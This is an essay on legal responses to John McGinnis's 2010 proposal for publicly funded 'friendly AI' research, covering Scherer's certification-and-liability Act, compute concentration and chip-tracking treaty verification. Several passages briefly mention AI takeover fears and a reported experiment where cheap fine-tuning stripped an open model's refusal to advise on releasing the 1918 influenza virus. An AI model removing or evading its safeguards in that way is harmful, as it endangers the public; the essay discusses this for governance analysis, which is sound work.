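# How later writing on AI law and governance answered John McGinnis's "Accelerating AI"

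## What McGinnis proposed in 2010

John O. McGinnis's *Accelerating AI* (2010), a sixteen-page essay in the online companion to the *Northwestern University Law Review*, is an early legal argument for paying researchers to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. McGinnis wanted the United States to fund work on "friendly AI", a term he took from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable machines. He opposed both banning AI research and regulating it heavily.

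McGinnis is a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University. According to the biography published with *Why We Need the Rich for Democracy & Tech Progress*, a January 2026 interview on the Modern CTO podcast, he clerked on the federal appeals court in Washington and worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel from 1987 to 1991. When he published "Accelerating AI" on 19 April 2010, he had little legal writing to build on. He observed in a footnote that AI "has not bulked large in legal scholarship" and cited a single article, by Lawrence Solum in 1992, on whether an AI could serve as a trustee. He wrote the essay in response to two *New York Times* articles from 2009, one on machines that might surpass human intelligence and the other on computer-driven warfare. He feared that the alarm in them would lead to bad law.

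### Why strong AI seemed plausible

McGinnis used "strong AI" to mean a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He expected such a machine to surpass human ability soon after it was built, because the methods that produced it could keep improving it. He thought that whether anyone could build one depended on three premises.

One is functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that thinking does not depend on the material that does it, so a computer could think, just as a brain can. The philosopher John Searle denies this. He imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules for handling the characters. The man gives good answers without understanding the questions or his replies. McGinnis sides with the usual reply that the whole system of man and rules understands Chinese even if the man does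 not.

The hardware premise rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. McGinnis followed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traced similar growth back more than a century, through vacuum tubes and electromechanical machines. On that trend, hardware would match the capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030. McGinnis still expected the match by mid-century if the trend slowed.

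McGinnis offered the least evidence for progress in software. His examples were a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 and cars that had driven themselves through city traffic. He granted that chess is a completely formal system and that driving poses a limited set of problems, but thought it natural for AI to start with well-defined problems and move on to less orderly ones. He claimed only that strong AI was "quite plausible", which is enough to support his policy. Later progress has supported this part of the essay. By August 2025, McGinnis (2025) could cite, in *America's Bet on AI*, models from two companies that had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

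### Against relinquishment

Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people would not be able to control such machines and should therefore give up the research that leads to them, which he called relinquishment. McGinnis treated him as the strongest opponent because Joy accepted that the benefits of AI might be enormous and still thought the risk greater. McGinnis replied that relinquishment would require a legal prohibition, and that no available prohibition would work.

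McGinnis argued that few countries would give up AI on their own, because computing power had become central to weapons and giving up AI would mean giving up military strength. The American military had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. If the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have even more reason to keep developing it. McGinnis thought this would harm the whole world, since he saw the United States as the main supplier of global peace. His prediction that states will not disarm themselves does not depend on that view of American power.

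McGinnis thought a treaty restricting AI would be much harder to verify than one restricting nuclear weapons. Persuading governments not to pursue nuclear weapons was already hard, and he cited Iran and North Korea as proof. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies, a lot of infrastructure, and resources that hardly anyone but a state commands, whereas strong AI might be reached by many routes, some not yet discovered. AI research is also cheap enough that it "can be done in a garage," he wrote, or at institutions no richer than colleges. The low cost would make it difficult for a government to enforce a ban even on its own residents, who could expect large commercial rewards for ignoring it.

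Joy had suggested that scientists take a kind of Hippocratic oath against research that might displace the human race. McGinnis thought this suggestion showed how hopeless it was to try to stop such research. Many scientists would refuse the oath because they did not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, and private industry would pay them to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

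All of these arguments concern bans. McGinnis extended his conclusion to regulation in general without examining licensing, testing requirements or liability rules. This is a large gap, because a government might be unable to stop a clever person from experimenting in a garage but still able to control what a company sells to the public. Matthew Scherer examined regulation in far more detail in his 2016 answer.

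### Malevolence and indifference

McGinnis also thought it was confused to fear that an advanced AI would want to take over. People imagine this because humans and other animals look after themselves first, a trait that evolved because animals that had it left more descendants. A machine need not have any such history, so nobody should assume that it will try to escape constraints or seize power.

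McGinnis allowed that something like the selfishness produced by evolution might arise if researchers developed AI through a tournament in which versions advance by defeating other versions. He also could not rule out that a "will to power" would emerge unplanned from other research. Still, he thought the greatest problem was a machine that was indifferent to human welfare and solved the problems people gave it in ways that hurt them. He judged this "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers could have the machine weigh human values in its decisions.

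The claim that AI can easily be programmed to be friendly is the weakest step in McGinnis's essay, and much of his argument depends on it. He supports it with a footnote citing the Singularity Institute's own program for friendly AI, but in another footnote he declines to rely on any detailed program for building one. On the same page as the claim, he says that the government has no sufficiently clear definition of a finished friendly AI. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a goal is easy to program without being able to say what it is.

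McGinnis responded separately to the fear of robots on the battlefield. He expected robots to make armies less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, and to let commanders use stun guns and other non-lethal force more often, since they would have fewer soldiers of their own to protect. He also expected robots to favor technically advanced countries, above all the United States. He acknowledged a tension between arming machines and making them friendly, but argued that military AI need not be strong AI. If competition pushed it to become strong AI, he thought the United States would have powerful reasons to restrain it, particularly with a friendly AI program already running.

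### The grant program

The Singularity Institute had described friendly AI as AI that seeks to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". McGinnis defined it much more modestly, as AI with human-like cognitive capacity that will not decide on its own to harm humans. His definition does not exclude an obedient machine that a malicious person uses as a weapon.

McGinnis hoped public grants would give developers an incentive to take safety seriously. He also hoped the grants would let people use friendly AI to find ways of guarding against more dangerous kinds, if it kept a head start in computing power. He conceded that none of this was guaranteed and claimed only that it was more feasible than relinquishment.

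McGinnis chose grants because officials did not know enough to list the requirements for a friendly AI project. Prizes had a similar defect, because friendly AI had no measurable goal, and perhaps no measurable milestone along the way. McGinnis cited work by William Masters and Benoit Delbecq, who had found that prizes are useful when the objective is difficult but feasible, the goal is clearly measurable, and an impartial authority pays out predictably.

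McGinnis took the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that awards grants for medical research, as his model. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would use peer review to choose projects designed to advance AI with appropriate safeguards. The program would start "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow once it had been shown to work. In a footnote, he suggested that peer review might replace regulation more widely, wherever a technical question is too complex for officials to settle by rule.

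An advantage of this design is that experts can rank proposals without agreeing on what the finished product will look like. But the program is supposed to expand only if it proves successful, and the lack of a clear measure of success, which rules out a prize, also makes that hard to prove. McGinnis did not say how much to spend, which agency should run the program or how Congress would know it was working. Read literally, his selection rule also excludes projects that would make existing systems safer without making them more capable.

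As McGinnis read the Singularity Institute's work, it agreed with him that relinquishment was infeasible but seemed to want no government involvement at all. He disagreed on the second point because he thought AI was "potentially friendly but not necessarily so", and that public support could give friendly AI the momentum to prevail.

### AI as a judge of other technologies

McGinnis's second reason for public support was that technology was changing faster than governments could assess it, and AI was the one new technology that could help assess the rest. He used global warming as his example. When energy-intensive machines spread, hardly anyone saw that they might heat the planet, and he expected the consequences of later technologies to arrive much sooner. Nanotechnology might bring anything from bodily damage by tiny particles to runaway self-copying machines, and biotechnology might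 lengthen lives enough to upset the makeup of populations. An AI that connected policies with consequences could serve as a "fire alarm". It could also reassure people when their fears were groundless, which mattered just as much to him because he thought such fears could suppress useful inventions.

McGinnis thought AI could help by drawing attention to unlikely dangers and giving some estimate of their odds, though he did not expect it to predict the future precisely. This benefit did not require strong AI, since weaker systems could already help sort data. It is a reason to fund AI that is good at analysis, whether or not anyone has solved the problem of friendliness. His two reasons for funding AI would therefore often support different projects.

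### What later writers could check

Some of the essay comes with dates attached. McGinnis expected computers to be generating testable hypotheses by 2020, thought unmanned aircraft might be the majority of American military aircraft by the same year, and guessed that robots might do most of the fighting in the wars of 2030 to 2035. His policy would survive if he were wrong about all of these. It is much more exposed on the following points:

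- Researchers can make progress toward strong AI cheaply and out of sight. If leading systems turn out to need large, scarce or conspicuous resources, this fails.
- States will not agree to limit AI, and could not verify an agreement if they made one.
- A country that regulates AI at home hands the lead to worse governments.
- Programmers can correct a machine's indifference to human welfare without great difficulty.
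- Expert panels can pick out good safety projects, and the money changes how developers build AI.
- Friendly AI can get ahead of other kinds and help to contain them.

### His later statements

McGinnis restated the proposal in his book *Accelerating Democracy* (2013) as "substantial government support for Friendly AI". The passages quoted in the review *Technologies of Future Governments and Electorates* do not mention modest beginnings. The reviewer, who worked in algorithmic trading, liked the book but thought its chapter on AI was the weakest. He complained that McGinnis had taken his ideas from a small circle around the Singularity Institute. The Institute pursued Friendly AI through mathematical proofs about self-improving machines, and these proofs were unlikely to give governments tools for analyzing data. The reviewer wanted the grants to go to machine learning, in which computers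 find solutions from data, because it was immediately useful and far less risky.

This criticism of McGinnis's two reasons for funding is sound. The reviewer's own distinction between risky strong AI and harmless machine learning has held up less well, because the language models that came to dominate AI are products of machine learning.

In 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was the biggest risk facing civilization and asked them to set up regulators. McGinnis replied in *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Law & Liberty, that Musk was "a bad social planner". He repeated his earlier argument about military advantage but now named China as the rival. He said China's larger population produced more data to train AI on, and that its universities leaned more toward the sciences. He therefore proposed green cards, after security vetting,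 for people with doctorates and for students accepted into American doctoral programs in computer science. He also argued that malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers would face less criticism for building it. He again proposed grants for friendly AI, but only in a single sentence.

They are absent from *America's Bet on AI*. There McGinnis praised three executive orders that President Trump issued in July 2025, and approved of the one on data centers because it relied more on deregulation than on subsidy. He wrote that AI was so promising that capital markets would fund it, and that the obstacle was government regulation. He presented AI as the most plausible source of the growth the country needed to escape its debts, and its development as a race with China. He did not discuss the danger of losing control of AI.

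He did discuss it a few months later, and sounded more worried than in 2010, when he had called the fear overblown. He told Modern CTO that people were "right to worry" that AI might slip out of human control or fall into the wrong hands, and called AI a hinge of human history. But he no longer looked to the government for safety research. He said it lacked both the money to hire the right people and the willingness to try unconventional approaches, and that the work would come from institutes funded largely by the rich. He called it "the height of folly" to expect an answer from "some bureaucratic committee". The interview was publicity for *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* (2026), his book defending the political role of wealth, so his emphasis on private donors is unsurprising. Even so, it is close to a reversal of his 2010 position. A panel of scientists is somewhat different from a committee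 of bureaucrats, but his complaints about money and caution would also apply to a federal grant program.

McGinnis's economic argument also changed. In 2010 he argued that because AI's benefits spill over to everyone, the government should help pay for it. In February 2026 he told City Journal (2026) that AI is a public good, essential to national security and useful against disease and climate change, but added, "The government can't produce this." He now used much the same premise to argue against taxing billionaires' wealth.

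McGinnis still opposes regulation, but his description of the industry has changed. In 2025 he described AI as dependent on a great deal of electricity and on data centers that take years to permit and build. The frontier companies he praised in 2026 depend on venture capital and very rich founders. He used these facts to argue for faster permits and against wealth taxes. They are also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that anyone can do AI research in a garage, which was one of his main reasons for thinking that no government could control it.

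## Matthew Scherer's answer in 2016

Six years after McGinnis's essay, Matthew Scherer, a practicing lawyer, agreed that a person could do AI research in a garage but still concluded that governments could regulate AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) used the essay as evidence that AI is hard to regulate, as an example of a policy that would not be enough by itself, and as a milder alternative to his own plan. He gave McGinnis only one quotation, a few footnotes and a couple of sentences near the end, but he took up the question McGinnis had skipped of what a government can do short of a ban.

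### What Scherer accepted

Scherer first used McGinnis's paper on pages 369–370, where he explained why AI resists ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs. He gave four reasons. AI research is discreet, since it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, since people working on a single component may live far apart. It is discrete, since people can design the parts of a system at different times and places without coordinating. It is opaque, since outsiders may be unable to tell what is happening inside a finished system. Regulators of nuclear plants or chemical factories had none of these problems, because they could see who was creating a danger and where. Scherer cited McGinnis for this contrast.

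Scherer then quoted McGinnis's remark that institutions "no richer than colleges" do AI research, and said that this overstated the resources needed. He wrote that anyone with an internet connection and a fairly modern computer, or even a smartphone, could contribute. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that its users can modify. By April 2015, they had made more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes. Those who gave a location in their profiles listed Switzerland, France, the United States and India.

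This correction is a little unfair, because McGinnis had already mentioned the garage in the same paragraph and added that AI research might need even less than a college has. Scherer also dated the essay to 2009, although it appeared in April 2010 and cites web pages that McGinnis visited that March and April. Scherer's page numbers are from the print version, which begins at page 1253. The online version (pages 366–381) words the quoted sentence slightly differently. The remark about colleges is on page 1262 in print and page 375 online, and the grant proposal is on page 1265 in print and page 377 online.

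Scherer shared more of McGinnis's pessimism than this quotation suggests. He thought many companies would move their AI work abroad if rules at home became too intrusive. He also thought a comprehensive treaty was a remote prospect, and pointed to the failures of the Doha trade talks and the Copenhagen climate conference. However, he said a treaty would remain remote only until countries had their own regulatory systems, or a strong consensus that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. On that view, national rules might come first and make a treaty easier to reach, a possibility McGinnis had not considered.

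### Where the argument turns

After listing difficulties, Scherer turned on pages 373–376 to who was building AI. Small, scattered groups can develop AI, but they will not necessarily develop the most important systems. Google had bought the British company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies it acquired in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had large projects. Scherer expected these companies' money and staff to give them a considerable advantage over small groups.

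Scherer thought computing power might widen the gap. By one estimate, the human brain performs about a billion billion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 could perform roughly a thirtieth of that, and an ordinary laptop tens of millions of times less. If strong AI turned out to need this much computing power, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build it for many years. He did not know whether the investment trend would continue or whether computing power would prove crucial.

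Scherer asked whether a government could regulate the organizations most likely to build powerful systems, whereas McGinnis had asked whether it could stop everyone from building them. A law that misses every hobbyist can still cover most of the danger, provided that hobbyists' systems remain much less powerful than those organizations' systems.

Scherer then cited the same corporate spending as an argument against public grants. He argued on page 376 that, without "truly exorbitant public spending", what companies were already investing in AI research would dwarf government investment. He did not expect voters to support spending on that scale without a disaster comparable to the Second World War. In a footnote, he cites McGinnis's plan next to a call for a "new Manhattan Project" for AI, which is an odd pairing because McGinnis had asked for something modest and cheap.

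Scherer's second objection was that developers might not adopt the results of safety research. Even if government-funded scientists discover how to make AI safer and publish their findings, developers still have to spend money to build the discovery into their products, and a grant program does not make them do so. Scherer concluded that subsidized research might complement a broader legal framework but could not replace it. Even this moderate conclusion counts against McGinnis, who had offered grants as the alternative to regulation.

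### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer proposed a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Congress would set the goal that AI be safe, secure, controllable by humans and aligned with human interests. A new independent agency, staffed by people with training or experience in AI, would write the detailed rules and certify systems. Courts would decide claims for compensation. The agency could not ban a product, only change how easily victims could sue over it.

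The makers and sellers of a certified system would face claims only for negligence, so a victim would have to prove that someone had failed to take reasonable care in designing, manufacturing or operating it. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict, meaning that companies would have to pay for harm even if no one had been careless. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

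To get a certificate, a developer would first run safety tests under the agency's rules. Scherer suggested that these rules might keep the tests off networked computers and away from robots or 3-D printers, so that a system could not affect the outside world. The developer would then give the agency its complete source code, test results and any other information relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. It could certify a system for some uses and not others. Sellers would lose their protection if they let distributors modify the product. If the parties disputed whether a system still matched its certified version, a judge would decide at what point it had changed, and companies responsible from that point on would face strict liability.

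Scherer divided the work this way because he saw serious faults in each institution. Legislators lack expertise. Courts act only after someone has been hurt, and they see one accident at a time, so they hear a lot about a technology's risks and little about its benefits. Agencies have more expertise, but they can take so long to issue a rule that the product is obsolete by the time the rule applies. The specialists they need may earn far more in industry, and experts on today's AI may misjudge future AI. Certification limits the damage from some of these faults, because if the agency wrongly refuses a certificate, the developer can still sell its product and accept the greater liability.

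The plan works less well when the agency wrongly certifies a system. Victims must then prove that the system was designed carelessly, even though Scherer himself says outsiders may be unable to understand it. Certification also suits products that stay the same after release, but Scherer had stressed that a learning system's behavior depends partly on what happens to it afterwards.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offered developers a similar bargain and dealt with part of this problem. It proposed that developers who opt in be certified by private bodies, which government would authorize and oversee, and protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball preferred to regulate the company rather than the model, partly because companies now adjust their models almost weekly. Scherer did allow a faster route for new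 versions of a certified system, but he suggested modeling it on the approval of generic drugs, which would hardly keep up with such frequent changes. Scherer would also have put companies that declined certification under strict liability, while Ball would leave them under the ordinary law.

### Why a developer might ignore free research

An example with invented figures shows how much Scherer's adoption objection depends on liability. Suppose public research produces a safety fix that would cost a developer $2 million to install and would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million, so installing the fix would be worthwhile for society.

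However, the developer saves only the part of the harm that it expects to pay for. If victims recover a fifth of their losses, the fix saves the developer $0.8 million but costs $2 million, so the developer skips it. If victims recover everything, the fix saves the full $4 million and the developer goes ahead. It breaks even if victims recover half their losses, since half of $4 million is the cost of the fix. The developer has the same free research in each case.

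Scherer suggested several reasons why victims might recover too little. They may be unable to tell which of many component makers was at fault. A court may decide that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do, and excuse the designer. Strict liability solves some of this because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, but it cannot make the developer in the illustration pay more than the $20 million it has. Joint and several liability helps here because victims can turn to a richer company that sold or used the system, which gives that company a reason to insist on the fix before it buys. For certified systems, Scherer proposed a public fund to pay victims when everyone responsible was insolvent. The fund would compensate people but would give a nearly bankrupt developer no new reason to be careful.

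Public research can also make liability work better. In a negligence case, a court will often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a developer ignored a published fix that cost $2 million and would probably have prevented $4 million in harm. The developer would have trouble arguing that it had been reasonable, but it might have had a good defense if no one had yet discovered the fix. This is a reason to want both grants and tort law, under which victims sue for compensation.

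### Scale and adoption

Scherer's objection from scale is weaker than it looks. He compared public grants with everything that companies spend on AI, most of which goes toward making systems more capable or selling them. The better comparison is with their spending on safety. Any number of developers can also use the same research finding. If ten developers face the risk in the illustration and all install the fix, they spend $20 million and prevent $40 million of expected harm. The research behind the fix would therefore have been worth paying for if it cost less than $20 million, even if the industry was spending billions on AI.

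This defense does not cover McGinnis's hope that friendly AI would keep a head start over more dangerous kinds. A head start depends on relative resources, so Scherer's comparison with private spending applies here. A modest grant program could lead to a useful safety technique, but it could not outpace Google's AI development.

McGinnis had a possible reply to the adoption objection. His grants were meant for projects that advanced AI, so the recipients would be building safeguards into their own systems. Scherer did not address this when he considered a program that would only research safety and publish the results. But the reply fails if the leading developers do not need the grants, so the two objections are stronger together. Companies that can spend $500 million on an acquisition have little reason to change their plans for a modest grant.

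McGinnis thought a machine's indifference to human welfare was easy to cure. Scherer did not mention this claim, but he thought aligning a machine's aims with human interests might be quite difficult. He borrowed an example from a standard textbook, in which a machine told to minimize human suffering concludes that it should kill everyone because people will always suffer. If Scherer was right, safety research is more valuable than McGinnis supposed, and a small program is less likely to be enough.

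Recent evidence supports the adoption objection, at least for some kinds of harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies. It concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. It judged the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, but common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove are still missing. More grants for basic research would do little to bring about common standards or adoption.

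In other areas, progress still depends on research. Casper and colleagues also called for tests that work even when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. Liability rules can't make companies use such methods before they exist. Companies may also adopt some fixes without legal pressure. Doubts about AI agents' reliability and security are putting customers off, so a developer that removes those doubts can expect more business. This incentive is much weaker when the risk falls on someone other than the customer.

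Regulation might even bring in money for some of the missing research. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, argues for licensing private organizations to verify the safety of AI systems, because the necessary tests do not exist yet and a market for verification would attract investment and talent. It says that overseeing AI receives "a rounding error" compared with the tens of billions spent on building it. Scherer's Act could have had a similar effect, since every applicant for a certificate would have had to run safety tests at its own expense. This is speculative, and developers would prefer tests they expect to pass, but it offers a way around the problem of scale without requiring Congress to match private budgets.

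### A less interventionist alternative

Scherer returned to McGinnis on pages 398–399, in a list of alternatives that he considered at least as plausible as his own Act. He wrote that a less interventionist program might resemble McGinnis's proposal, "perhaps combined with strong tort rules" that penalize developers who ignore the research. He thought the subsidies might have a significant effect if more data on how AI behaves turned out to be closely linked to safety. He also listed compulsory insurance, laws requiring companies to publish their code, and approval before sale on the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

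Combining grants with tort rules is better than McGinnis's plan, because the grants would produce the fix in the illustration and the tort rules would give the developer a reason to install it. But Scherer gave the idea only a few lines. He did not say how a court would decide which findings a developer should have known about, or how soon after publication the developer had to act on them.

Scherer describes McGinnis's plan as a government entity "devoted to subsidizing AI safety research", but leaves out that McGinnis wanted to speed up AI so that it could help assess other technologies. A reader who knew the proposal only from Scherer would think McGinnis was cautious and wanted a light safety policy.

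The summary also omits McGinnis's military argument against regulation. When Scherer wrote of an "AI arms race", he meant companies competing to buy startups and hire researchers. The military argument applies less to his Act than to a ban, because the Act deals mainly with commercial products and allows research under test conditions. The Act could still slow companies whose work the armed forces use, and Scherer did not discuss whether the added safety would justify slowing them.

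Later writers have noticed the certification plan in particular. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* mentions the Act and its agency in a single sentence, then argues that restricting all AI development would sacrifice benefits such as cancer detection and fewer aircraft collisions. This argument works better against relinquishment than against Scherer, whose Act would not have prohibited any system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites him in a discussion of regulatory certification.

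Scherer later turned to the use of AI in the workplace. By October 2023 he was senior policy counsel for workers' rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that advocates for civil rights. In *The Promise and the Peril of AI in the Workplace*, his testimony to New York legislators, Scherer (2023) discussed software that screens job applicants and monitors employees. He called for "strong regulation", including compulsory audits before and after employers start using hiring tools, and described New York City's existing law on such tools as "wholly inadequate". He did not discuss publicly funded safety research in the testimony, and does not seem to have returned to that subject since 2016.

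## Whether AI development can be regulated

Few writers besides Scherer cite McGinnis's essay, but many more have discussed his claim that governments cannot effectively regulate AI research. The evidence on that claim has changed a good deal since 2010.

### Who else cites the essay

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) survey proposals for dealing with strong AI, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They cite McGinnis as wanting the government to fund safe AI and leave AI development unregulated. They also cite him, alongside other writers, on secrecy, low infrastructure needs and rivalry between states as obstacles to regulation. These references are brief, and the section on regulation does not discuss his plan for peer-reviewed grants.

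Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, so McGinnis had a reader in the same small circle from which he took the idea of friendly AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy took the obstacles seriously but, unlike McGinnis, supported regulation in general, though they did not know which form would work best. They replied that cutting-edge research usually requires major investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect, and that many technologies have come under international regulation. They also thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They agreed with McGinnis about relinquishment, because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had given up for good.

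LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, cites the essay twice. Its account of McGinnis's proposal matches the survey's almost word for word, so it is hardly an independent reading. It sets his remark about garages against Scherer's reply that governments and large corporations do more and more of the work. It also mentions Kaushal and Nolan, who argued in 2015 that regulation would favor any project willing to evade it. They proposed government funding for projects that met particular criteria, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Their position is close to McGinnis's, but the entry doesn't connect the two.

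The legal articles contain even less direct response to McGinnis. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, called for a treaty covering AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the plan, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson does not cite McGinnis in his discussion of AI, but both use Iran and North Korea as evidence. McGinnis cited them to argue against a treaty, while Wilson used them to show how hard it is to remove a dangerous technology once a state has it, which is a reason to agree on rules early.

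Lerner's *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018) comes closest to McGinnis's argument. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, wrote that AI experiments need little capital and that individuals or small groups can conduct them "under the radar". He doesn't cite the 2010 essay, but he cites three of McGinnis's other works, mostly on the advantages of letting many jurisdictions try different policies. These include *Accelerating Democracy*, the book in which McGinnis repeated his proposal. Lerner suggested that computer scientists adopt voluntary guidelines, as biologists did for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. Earlier in the paper, however, he had doubted that scientists would give up pioneering experiments when no government prohibited them and the rewards were enormous. McGinnis had rejected Joy's oath for much the same reason.

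In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin complained that legal scholars had said little about whether to regulate AI as a technology, as opposed to its particular uses. They named two notable exceptions, neither of them McGinnis. They want both ex ante regulation that reaches research and development and investment in safety technology, two policies that McGinnis had presented as alternatives.

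In the citations found so far, specialists mention "Accelerating AI" in passing, though other citations probably exist. McGinnis's arguments are still worth testing, because people who have never read him rely on them.

### Cheap and hidden research

McGinnis's remark about garages is now badly wrong about how companies build leading models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the cost of training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at about $170 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4 in 2025. These figures leave out most of the cost of staff and of earlier failed experiments.

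The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. That figure covers 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and it excludes earlier research. The run used 2,048 specialized chips, a scale that a university might manage but a hobbyist could not.

A few companies also own most of the compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 large computing clusters and found that companies' share of the total performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The exact shares are uncertain because the data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity. The largest cluster, built by xAI in Memphis, had 200,000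 chips that cost about $7 billion, and it drew as much power as 250,000 households, so it would be hard to hide.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a race among a handful of companies in which the only limits are financial and physical. If so, a government that wants to regulate the leaders at least knows who they are, though that is not always enough. Wilson describes how opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer tunnel, asked courts in several countries to stop it because they feared it might destroy the Earth. Every attempt failed, even though everyone knew where the collider was and who ran it.

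Much of this advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and change it. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused to help a user who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. After about $200 of further training, it gave step-by-step advice. The files for a leading open model of that period took up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on many smartphones, and could be downloaded in a little over an hour.

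As Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But the experiment still shows that regulation has to act before a company publishes a model's weights, while a government can set conditions on their release. Afterwards, the government has very little control over what people do with them. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones, so rules that bind only the leading companies may not delay the danger for long.

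Matching the performance of an existing model also becomes less expensive over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued and chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $170 million today would cost about $2.7 million after four years, or six halvings. A licensing rule that applied above a fixed cost would then no longer cover it. Basing the threshold on ability instead would keep the model covered, but officials would have to supervise far more developers.

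McGinnis was writing about research, which is broader than training. A small group can still think of a better method and test it on a few chips, and an agency probably could not prevent this without watching many people. But the group would normally need a large training run to turn the method into a leading system, and regulators could detect that run.

American law might also prevent a government from adopting regulation that is practically feasible. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examined proposals to license models and to classify AI research as secret. They concluded that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but that this does not rule out regulation. An agency would also need proper authority from Congress and would have to follow administrative law. These limits are reasons to draft a rule carefully, but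 they are far from enough to support McGinnis's claim that no rule could work.

Some opponents of regulation now make a different argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends relying on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, rather than passing new statutes for each new technology. It argues that such statutes entrench established companies and suppress experimentation. This objection may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with McGinnis's. If regulation can suppress experiments, it does affect what people build, and the dispute is about whether that effect is desirable.

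### Checking a treaty

McGinnis qualified his prediction about treaties more than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that prohibitions would fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". The technology has since become easier to inspect, because the leading AI systems now need a lot of infrastructure, as nuclear weapons do.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an early version of this idea from the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and which governments could easily regulate. The point is stronger today because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

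Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, described how inspectors could check whether developers had followed agreed rules when training a model. Chip makers and governments would track large quantities of chips so that no one could build up a secret stock. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would log the whole training run, and inspectors would later check that the log led to the saved records. They could then tell whether the run had broken a rule, for instance by using too much compute or skipping a required test.

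Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a state uses 5% of its declared chips for forbidden training, and that examining a chip always reveals this. An inspector who examines 100 declared chips at random has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of missing all the offending ones. Sampling declared chips will not reveal a hidden data center, so the scheme depends on keeping track of chips from the factory onward. Chips sold before the treaty are a problem, and so is a country that learns to make its own.

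Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Some use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The paper concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. It added that the system would need safeguards against abuse by whoever ran it. The plan does not cover small experiments or the modification of published model weights.

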